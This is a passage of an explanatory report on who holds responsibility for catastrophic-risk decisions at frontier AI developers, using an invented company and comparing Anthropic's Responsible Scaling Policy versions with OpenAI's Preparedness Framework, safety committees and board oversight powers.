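# Who Holds Responsibility for Catastrophic-Risk Decisions at Frontier AI Developers

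## What does it mean to be responsible for a catastrophic-risk decision?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and several companies in China. Many of them have published a frontier safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic introduced the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

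The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass harm. California's frontier AI law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The usual worries are that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, that it could carry out large cyberattacks, or that people could lose control of it. A framework usually describes how the company plans to measure these dangers, but is often less clear about who in the company will judge the results, partly because people use "responsible" for several different jobs.

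### Thresholds, safeguards and residual risk

In a typical framework, the company chooses a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and promises stronger safeguards for models that reach it. It tests its models to see whether they reach the threshold. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model).

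METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a sample threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold when it can solve, half the time, offensive hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must be able to protect its weights from most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of any customer who wants the advanced hacking abilities.

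Safeguards rarely remove a risk altogether, so someone has to judge whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is small enough. Some industries use a numerical limit. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, point to aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They want AI developers to set a comparable figure, called a risk tolerance, and use it to work out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of capability. A developer that could not reach the required strength would halt development until it could. In February 2025 they knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set its tolerance in this way. Without such a figure, accepting a residual risk depends on someone's judgment, so it matters a good deal who makes the decision.

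### Five functions

When people say that someone at an AI company is "responsible" for catastrophic risk, they may have any of five functions in mind:

1. Testing the model, which means running the evaluations and reporting what the model can do.
2. Making the threshold determination, the finding that the model has or has not reached a capability threshold.
3. Recommending what the company should do about it.
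4. Making the release decision, which means accepting the residual risk and deploying the model, or holding it back.
5. Overseeing the people who do all this and, if the overseer has the power, reversing what they decided.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to launch a model on 15 June. Its framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives "substantial help" to a person with basic training in biology who is trying to produce a dangerous pathogen. The results of the last biology test come in on 1 June.

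The testers asked two groups of volunteers to write plans for a set of laboratory tasks. One group had a search engine, the other had a search engine and the model, and specialists graded the plans. The group with the model scored 2.4 times as high. The testers reported this result with a wide margin of error and noted that some volunteers barely used the model. Although the testers have only produced a measurement, their work affects everything that follows, because a team that does not test a model hard will underestimate it.

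Somebody now has to decide whether 2.4 amounts to "substantial help". One of Larkfield's biologists argues that a good written plan is a long way from a working pathogen. Another replies that the true ratio could well be above 3, and that skilled users would get more out of the model than the volunteers did. Both have a point, and the framework has no formula for settling the question. If the final decision-maker finds the model below the threshold, the launch goes ahead on 15 June without the stronger safeguards, and nobody has to sign for the residual risk. The threshold determination can therefore matter as much as the release decision, even though it looks like a technical finding. It is also open to pressure. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic defended its 2026 rewrite of its own policy partly by arguing that the old version had rewarded the company for not declaring a threshold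 reached, because the declaration would have brought costly safeguards or even a pause.

Suppose the finding at Larkfield is yes, and a safety committee meets on 5 June to consider three options. The company could delay the launch by two months to build a proper filter for biology requests. It could launch on time, but only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Or it could keep its current filter, which stopped 94% of dangerous requests in trials, and launch to everyone. The committee recommends launching to checked customers. Its members are senior and know the subject better than anyone else at the company, but their recommendation is not binding.

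The chief executive reads the paper on 8 June. A competitor released a strong model the week before. She chooses the general launch with the existing filter, which let through 6% of dangerous requests in trials. She has accepted the residual risk, including that failure rate, on behalf of the company and, in effect, of a public that had no say.

Larkfield's board has a risk committee, which can still overrule the decision if it sees the file before launch and has the power to order a delay. If it receives only a quarterly summary, it will learn of the decision in July. On 22 June, after the release, an outside researcher finds a wording that gets past the filter almost every time. It then matters whether anyone besides the chief executive can take the model offline.

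Only the chief executive decided to release Larkfield's model, but five people could truthfully say they are responsible for biological risk there: the head of testing, the biologist with the last word, the chair of the safety committee, the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee.

### Four kinds of holder, and how to classify a clause

For each function there are four possible answers to the question of who holds it. The sample wording below is again Larkfield's.

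| Holder | Meaning | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | An individual whom the company has publicly identified as holding the responsibility | "Ines Varga, our Chief Safety Officer, approves each launch." |
| Named office | A job title that carries the responsibility, whether or not the company has published who holds it | "The Chief Safety Officer approves each launch." |
| Collective body | A council, committee or group that holds the responsibility jointly | "The Safety Council approves each launch." |
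| Unassigned | The decision rests with "the company" or "leadership", with no indication of who that is | "We launch a model only once we judge the risk acceptable." |

To classify a clause, we look first at the verb, which identifies the function, and then at the subject, which identifies who holds it. The functions are testing ("evaluates"), threshold determination ("determines"), recommending ("advises"), the release decision ("approves"), and oversight ("oversees" or "reviews"). If the subject is "we" or the company, or if the sentence is passive and names no agent, the function is unassigned. We classify each function separately, so a company can have a named office for threshold determinations but no specific holder for the release decision.

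Broad phrases such as "is responsible for", "leads" or "is accountable for" do not by themselves establish who makes the release decision. If two officers must both sign, each counts as a named office, because either can block the release. A committee with a named chair is still a collective body unless only the chair has a vote. If no sentence in the framework assigns the decision, it is unassigned, even though the chief executive presumably has the last word on launches at most companies.

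Two examples illustrate this rule. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer "oversees compliance" with the company's policy. Judging by those words alone, this is a named office with an oversight function. In the summary of METR's template, a model goes forward "only when corresponding risk is deemed acceptable". This sentence concerns release but doesn't identify who judges the risk, so the release decision is unassigned. The template has a separate part on allocating responsibilities, where a company that adopted it could name who decides.

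The rule is limited because it measures a framework's wording rather than anyone's actual power. A company with a vague framework may have a precise internal rule that it has never published, and an officer with a clear right to refuse may never dare to use it. How companies acted when a model came near a threshold is therefore separate, and sometimes better, evidence.

### What has pressed companies to assign roles

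Governments have pushed developers towards clearer roles on four occasions since 2024, with very different degrees of precision.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that the British and South Korean governments announced. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish frameworks and to go ahead with a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They also promised to develop internal accountability frameworks, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The commitments do not specify an office or a person, so a company could keep this promise with a committee or with an internal chart that nobody outside sees.

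California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made the framework a legal requirement. In the passage METR quotes, the framework must describe how "the large frontier developer" approaches a list of matters, so the duty falls on the company as a whole. Williams and Freund note that the act also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it carries no penalties and no federal agency supervises compliance. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech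 czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives their reports. These layers are mostly forms of testing and oversight, and none of them assigns the decision to release a model or names an executive. The chief executives (for OpenAI, its president) signed personally, but the commitments are made by their companies.

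The most detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from 2025. Following the Code is optional, since a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission's enforcement powers over such models began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Measure 8.1 of the chapter, as printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, has four roles:

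- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership, which means managing the risks, belongs to executives who also run the activities that create them, such as a Head of Research or a Head of Product.
- Support and monitoring, including the risk assessments, belongs to at least one other executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
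- Assurance, which means checking that the whole process is adequate, belongs to someone like a Head of Internal Audit.

Smaller companies may make do with less, for instance a single board member in place of the oversight committee.

### Why a famous safety executive may decide nothing

The European scheme helps explain how a company can hire a well-known scientist as Vice President for its safety framework (the Code lists almost exactly this title among its examples), put her in charge of every risk assessment, and still leave her unable to delay a launch. She would hold the monitoring role, and the duties Measure 8.1 lists for that role do not include a say over release. At Larkfield, she would run the tests and probably chair the safety committee, but the chief executive would still choose the general launch.

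There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. An executive who decides on launches faces the same commercial pressure as everyone else who wants the product out, and she cannot credibly check her own decision. Campos and colleagues also separate these roles. They propose a risk owner who is personally responsible for managing a particular risk, board-level oversight of senior management's decisions, and an audit function isolated enough from peer pressure to challenge those decisions. Their risk owner need not have any say over whether a model is released.

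The argument against giving the safety executive only an advisory role is that advice works only while the person who decides is willing to take it. A company could partly address this by giving the safety executive a veto, or by requiring the chief executive to explain to the board in writing any decision to overrule a recommendation. Either measure would keep the safety executive outside the product organisation and still make her hard to ignore. Outsiders can learn whether a company has adopted such a measure only if it publishes the relevant clause.

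Prominent titles are a poor guide to who is responsible for a catastrophic-risk decision. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI has a head of preparedness, and the press can easily treat the roles as equivalent because each person seems to be in charge of catastrophic risk. Whether either of them can stop a launch depends on what their company's framework authorizes them to do.

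## What does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, decides with the chief executive whether the company has properly assessed the catastrophic risks of its models and whether it may go on to develop or deploy them. The two make "the ultimate determination" on both questions under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026.

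Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The joint decision has been part of the policy since at least version 2.0, from October 2024. Since then, Anthropic has changed what the chief executive and the officer must decide. It has also given new powers to its board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on changes to the policy.

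| | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold determination | Chief executive and officer | Part of a Risk Report, which the chief executive and the officer approve | As in 3.0 |
| Release decision | Chief executive and officer | Chief executive and officer | Chief executive and officer |
| When the board and the Trust learn of a decision | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after approval of the Risk Report | As in 3.0, with regular briefings for the Trust |
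| When the board and the Trust must approve | Never | When the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that other developers create | As in 3.0 |
| Changes to the policy | Chief executive and officer propose, board approves in consultation with the Trust | Same | Same |

### Version 1.0: a promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels, which set increasingly strict rules on security, testing and use. They are loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. The company promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could build a model but could not yet meet the requirements for that model's level. It added in a footnote that a competitor's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too.

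The pause promise is worded with "we", so the wording alone doesn't show who would have ordered a pause. The role of Responsible Scaling Officer already existed, since the changelog lists an expansion of its duties in version 2.0. The board seems to have had a more technical job in this period. The same changelog implies that directors approved the danger tests in advance, a practice Anthropic ended in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often.

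### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: two reports, two approvals

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) set out a procedure with two reports. In one, the Capability Report, staff would argue that a model was still far enough below each capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the argument succeeded. If it failed, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even if nobody had shown that it had.

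The company then needs the stronger protections of the ASL-3 standard, and staff write a Safeguards Report to argue that these protections work. The chief executive and the officer again decide whether the argument is good enough and settle "any deployment-related issues". Before going ahead, they send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the Trust.

If approval was refused and Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard immediately, the chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures that provided the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those measures were inadequate, the company promised to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, to delete its weights. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

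Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this procedure. Its changelog records new thresholds and a narrower security standard since version 2.0, but no change in who decides. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and was in force when Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 later that month.

Under these rules, staff at Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, would have had to argue that the model was well short of "substantial help", and given the biology test result, they would probably have failed. The company would then have had to treat the threshold as reached, whichever of its two biologists was right. The chief executive could not have chosen the general launch on her own, because the officer would also have had to accept the existing filter. The board would have received the file before 15 June, but the policy would not have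 required its consent.

### Version 3: one report on everything

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both reports with a single Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that could add significant risks. The company's experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer then approve it.

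Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments". The company also no longer promises to keep its own risks below an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

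The policy is now less clear about who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. A Risk Report must discuss "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds", where "we" again means the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have a role only because they approve the report as a whole. I would still attribute the decision to them, but that requires much more inference than it did under the wording of version 2.2.

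The report must also explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to decide whether a model met a standard. They now have to weigh possible mass deaths against benefits such as safety research, and there is no formula for doing so.

Timing has also changed. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a launch can easily fall between two reports. If Larkfield had approved its last Risk Report in April, its June launch would have come before the next one. For a significantly more capable model, the company would have to publish a separate risk analysis, but the clause requiring it does not specify who approves it. The officer's authority over the June launch would rest mainly on a line in the list of duties: "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk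 assessments". That line is broad enough to cover the launch, but it is vague because "relevant" is not defined.

### The officer's other duties

Version 2.2 gives the officer seven duties and version 3.4 gives six. Both lists are open-ended, and some powers appear elsewhere in the documents.

| Duty or power | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve decisions on models | Training or deployment, based on capability and safeguard assessments | Development or deployment, based on risk assessments |
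| Approve Risk Reports | No such reports | Yes, with the chief executive |
| Propose changes to the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships | Yes | Yes |
| Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including resources | Yes | Yes |
| Receive and address reports of noncompliance | Yes | Yes, as one of several recipients |
| Tell the board promptly about serious noncompliance | Yes | The company as a whole has this duty |
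| Interpret the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Order a full assessment of a model at the officer's own discretion | Yes | No such power |
| Limit further training of a model just below a threshold | Yes | No such power |
| Judge that Anthropic has cut too much from a public Risk Report | No such reports | Yes, alone |

Version 3.0 removed two small powers that belonged to the officer alone. Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, or when six months of improvements had built up, but the officer could order one sooner. If a model came out just below a threshold, Anthropic could normally scale up training before the ASL-3 measures were ready, to at most four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The officer could set a lower limit.

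The power over redactions is new in version 3.0. An outside organisation must review a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions leave out such information, so the chief executive can't overrule the officer on this point. The power has no effect until Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable. Under version 3.4, that means AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

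Anthropic has reduced the officer's role in handling reports of noncompliance, mostly for good reasons. The officer approves releases and would be an awkward sole judge of whether a release broke the rules. Under version 2.2, staff could report a suspected breach anonymously to the officer, or to the board if the report concerned the officer's own conduct. Since version 3.0, staff have had a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company also updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate.

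We have one modest example of compliance review from the policy's first year. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists several lapses the company found in 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the lapses to pose minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality work.

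That may well be right, but the case points to a weakness in the officer's role. The officer oversees compliance with the policy and also proposes changes to it, so the officer can respond to a missed deadline by proposing a longer one. The board has to approve the change, and Anthropic publishes it, so outsiders can at least see what happened.

### What the board and the Trust decide

The board and the Trust ordinarily receive decisions rather than make them. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to share a decision to deploy with them before moving forward, which gave them a chance to object. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer must share their decision "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, but Anthropic does not promise that the board will see the decision before the company acts on it.

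Version 3.0 introduced one exception, the only case in which a release decision needs the consent of the board and the Trust. Anthropic may argue that its own risks are justified because other developers create similar risks anyway, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If this argument "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic had rejected the same argument in its 2023 footnote.

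The clause does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role. Presumably the chief executive and the officer do, since they approve the report. They could avoid the extra approval by presenting a decision as justified mainly by its benefits. The board and the Trust would still receive the full report, but they could object only after the chief executive and the officer had approved it.

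The Trust has gained more authority than the board has since February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) only required the company to consult the Trust about the choice of outside reviewers. Version 3.2, from late April, let the Trust approve the reviewers and request an outside review of any Risk Report, and entitled it to regular briefings. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic into changing its plans, but the Trust cannot use one to stop a launch.

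The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them in consultation with the Trust, which has no veto. The board therefore has firmer control over the policy than over any particular model.

### Who has held the office

Versions 2.2 and 3.4 describe the officer only as "a designated member of staff", without giving a name. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published on 15 October alongside version 2.0, announced that Jared Kaplan, co-founder and Chief Science Officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, co-founder and Chief Technology Officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer.

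That announcement identifies Kaplan by name as the Responsible Scaling Officer as of October 2024. The policy creates the office without naming its holder, so Anthropic could replace him without changing the policy. Version 3.4 came almost two years after his appointment and does not show whether he still holds the office.

McCandlish and Kaplan both held other senior technical jobs while serving as officer. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a Chief Science Officer would fit the ownership role better than the separate monitoring role. A co-founder who understands the models is harder to ignore than a compliance manager, but he also has a stake in their success. Version 3.4 of the policy does not bar the officer from holding another senior technical job.

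### What the officer cannot do alone

The officer cannot approve a release without the chief executive. I think the officer can also block one, though this is less certain. A Risk Report goes to both of them "for final review and approval", and approving deployment decisions is one of the officer's listed duties, which suggests that a release needs both approvals. But Anthropic has no published rule for what happens when they disagree.

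A chief executive determined to launch could argue that the phrase "the CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" requires a joint discussion but not two separate votes. The officer could reply that the policy requires approval from both. Under version 3.4, the officer has the stronger argument on paper, because the officer's duties also include making judgment calls on interpretation. In version 2.2, a footnote allowed either the officer or the chief executive to resolve an unintended ambiguity.

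The officer's power also depends on who can remove the officer, and version 3.4 of the policy has no clause on appointment, term or dismissal. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to sign, the veto is weaker than it appears. The board could intervene, and an employee who thought the company had bypassed the officer could report a breach. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, so a serious dispute about its contents would be hard to keep quiet. But these checks apply only after a conflict has started, and the policy does not require anyone to tell the board that the officer disagreed.

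### Did version 3 widen or narrow the office?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still approves decisions on models, and those decisions now involve a broader judgment about risks and benefits. But the officer no longer has sole power over testing or training, and a refusal no longer triggers a fixed sequence of safeguards, withdrawal and pause.

Under version 2.2, if unclear evidence left the officer doubting that a model was safely below a threshold, the officer could decline to accept the Capability Report, and the stronger safeguards would follow. Under version 3.4, the officer can decline to approve the Risk Report, but then has to argue for a particular remedy. The chief executive can answer that a delay would only help less careful competitors, which is close to Anthropic's stated reason for rewriting the policy.

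The old commitments had an exception: in another footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, creating a serious risk for the world. The automatic consequences also discouraged the company from declaring that a threshold had been reached, as Anthropic argued. An officer who can acknowledge a danger without triggering a pause may be more candid about it. Whether that candour leads to more caution depends on what the officer and the chief executive do next.

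Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations that involve a highly capable model. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated explicitly that the company may pause in other circumstances. The officer can withhold approval in those cases, but no rule requires a delay.

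## Who decides at OpenAI?

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model that could cause a catastrophe, or picks someone else to decide. Before that, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges how dangerous the model is and recommends what to do about it. The board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI introduced this arrangement in December 2023 and has kept it through a full rewrite of its framework and a large turnover of safety staff.

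OpenAI has also had a head of preparedness, but none of the company's published rules gives the holder a say over release.

### The beta framework of December 2023

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated its models in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. The ratings ran from low to critical, and each model received one rating before safeguards and another after. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

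The Preparedness team ran the evaluations, kept a scorecard of the ratings, forecast what future models might be able to do, and sent a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask the SAG to handle its report urgently.

The SAG assessed each case, and its chair sent the case to "OpenAI Leadership" with a draft of the next steps. The chair also sent it to the board and back to the Preparedness team, so the testers could see how the SAG had interpreted their evidence. OpenAI defined its leadership as "the CEO or a person designated by them", and that person made all decisions by default. The board could reverse any decision or order a different course of action.

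The document ends with two example scenarios that illustrate the process. In one, the team finds that a newly trained model has reached a high level of persuasive ability. The SAG chair accepts the evidence, which blocks deployment until safeguards bring the rating down to medium. The chair then goes to the leadership, which agrees with the rating and the plan. In the other scenario, the team discovers a better way of prompting models and forecasts that the next one will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The SAG and the chief executive agree, and the company holds back further training until it has the safeguards.

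In both scenarios the chief executive has to accept the rating as well as the remedy, so he, rather than the specialists, has the final say even on whether a threshold has been crossed. Everyone in the scenarios agrees, so they are a poor guide to how a dispute would be settled.

The beta framework does not mention a head of preparedness, although the post already existed. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) described the preparedness team's work to a US Senate forum twelve days before the framework came out. KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* reported that Mądry was on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to run the team. The board had the final say only in the sense that it could overturn a release. If it did nothing, the chief executive's decision stood.

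The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the directors' power to overrule decisions because it gave them an option short of firing the chief executive. They had fired Sam Altman the month before, and he was back within days. The blogger also asked how anyone could be sure that directors would stay informed, and whether this power would work in practice.

### What the Safety Advisory Group decides

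OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version on 15 April 2025. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, instead of four ratings. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping people with basic training make known biological weapons. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a High model and while developing a Critical one.

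OpenAI applies these thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher bar than the one in California's law.

Appendix B, a single page, contains the decision rules, and the body of the framework explains how the SAG applies them. The first step is to determine whether the framework covers a deployment. It covers any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. That includes every frontier model the company plans to release and some powerful agents that only its own staff will use. When it is unclear whether a model qualifies, the SAG makes the final decision.

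Staff then run automated evaluations on the model and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which means gathering slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. OpenAI says the SAG can find that a model has not crossed the threshold when the automated results stay below warning levels the company set in advance. If the results exceed those levels, the SAG would therefore normally find that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research. But the SAG is not limited to these options and may weigh all the evidence as it sees fit.

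For a model above a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the residual risk. The SAG can express confidence in the safeguards and recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

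Under this procedure, the two biologists at Larkfield, the invented company whose biology test gave a ratio of 2.4, could at least have taken their disagreement to the SAG. The SAG would have decided whether 2.4 amounted to "substantial help". If its members had split, the chair would have decided, because Appendix B lets the chair make "any final decisions needed for the SAG".

That clause makes the SAG somewhat less collective than its name suggests. OpenAI has no published rule on voting or on recording dissent. A chair with a strong view could, in principle, turn a minority opinion into the group's finding. OpenAI does promise to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information.

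### What the chief executive decides

All of the SAG's recommendations go to OpenAI Leadership, which still means the chief executive or a designated person. Appendix B makes that one person responsible for "accepting any residual risks" and for deciding whether to deploy. Few frontier frameworks assign the release decision as clearly. The chief executive also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and decides what resources to give the work.

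Because the chief executive can designate someone else, an outsider cannot infer from the framework alone that Altman personally approved a given release. The framework does not specify how the chief executive makes the designation, whether it must be in writing, or whether anyone outside the company will learn of it. The clause may be ordinary, since a chief executive needs a deputy when unavailable.

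The SAG's job is in some tension with the chief executive's. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and the SAG is responsible for assessing whether it has. Yet the leadership can reject the SAG's recommendation and accept the residual risk. If Larkfield had these rules, its committee could recommend a launch restricted to checked customers, and the chief executive could still choose the general launch with the filter that misses 6% of dangerous requests. She would say she had judged the risk low enough, the committee would disagree, and only the board could overrule her.

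Appendix B clarifies that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, because the SAG cannot "filibuster". The beta version had the same clause. There is a reasonable argument for it, since a committee that has to act before anyone else can act could delay an emergency measure, such as taking a dangerous model offline, or fail to finish its work. But OpenAI did not limit the clause to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer. Read literally, it also lets the chief executive approve a launch while the SAG is still asking for more tests.

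Such a bypass would be hard to see from outside. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasoning for the decision, but it doesn't promise to publish what the SAG recommended or whether the chief executive followed it.

The SAG also depends on the chief executive for its membership. Its members serve one-year terms, and the leadership may reappoint them. A member who opposes a launch may therefore lose her seat when her term ends, without anyone having to dismiss her. Rotation has the advantage of bringing in people who did not design the existing safeguards and have less reason to defend them. In the beta, the leadership had to consult the board on these appointments, but the 2025 version does not require this.

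### What the board can do

The board's Safety and Security Committee receives "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports and information from the leadership. Under Appendix B, the power to reverse a decision or order a different one belongs to the full board. A release does not require advance approval from either the committee or the board.

The two versions of the framework differ more on what the directors receive than on what they may do.

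| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Preparedness team | Unassigned ("we", "our team") |
| Threshold determination | SAG assesses, chief executive or designee makes the final decision | SAG determines, chief executive or designee makes "all final decisions" |
| Recommendation | SAG | SAG |
| Release decision | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee |
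| Appointment of the SAG | Chief executive or designee, in consultation with the board | Chief executive or designee |
| Information for directors | Monthly reports and the papers on each case, without having to ask | Visibility into processes, and reports on request |
| Power to reverse | Board | Board |

Under the beta, directors would have received a warning every month without asking, but now they may need to know what to ask. A good committee will ask for the file on every important model, and OpenAI's may well do so, but Appendix B sets no deadline for delivering it. If the file arrives after the launch, the board can order the company to withdraw the model, but that is much harder than postponing a release.

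OpenAI's directors also have less say over rule changes than Anthropic's board, which must approve each new version of its company's policy. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then follows the standard procedure. The chief executive therefore makes the final decision on changes to the document that defines the chief executive's own powers, unless the board reverses it.

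OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The policy identifies who makes this judgment only as "we" and does not require the board's consent. Anthropic's policy does require board consent when a decision relies heavily on a similar argument.

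### The head of preparedness

Mądry held the post when OpenAI published the beta. The post was vacant by December 2025, and OpenAI advertised for a successor. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, as The Verge reported.

No step in Appendix B requires a head of preparedness, so the vacancy left no step unfilled. The only individual safety executive the appendix mentions is "the safety organization leader", who works with the SAG to oversee how the company carries out the framework but has no separate power to approve or block a model.

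A head of preparedness can still have a great deal of influence. Whoever runs the tests chooses how hard to test a model, which results to present first, and when to tell the SAG that the evidence is too weak. The framework describes the SAG as a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, so it could include the head of preparedness, but Appendix B doesn't reserve a seat for the post. Any influence over release would come from the quality of the evidence, a personal seat on the SAG, or the chief executive's willingness to listen.

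### The Frontier Governance Framework names companies

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its new legal obligations. It is the company's official framework under California's frontier AI act and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European Union's Code of Practice. It uses California's lower threshold for catastrophe. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are outside the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories.

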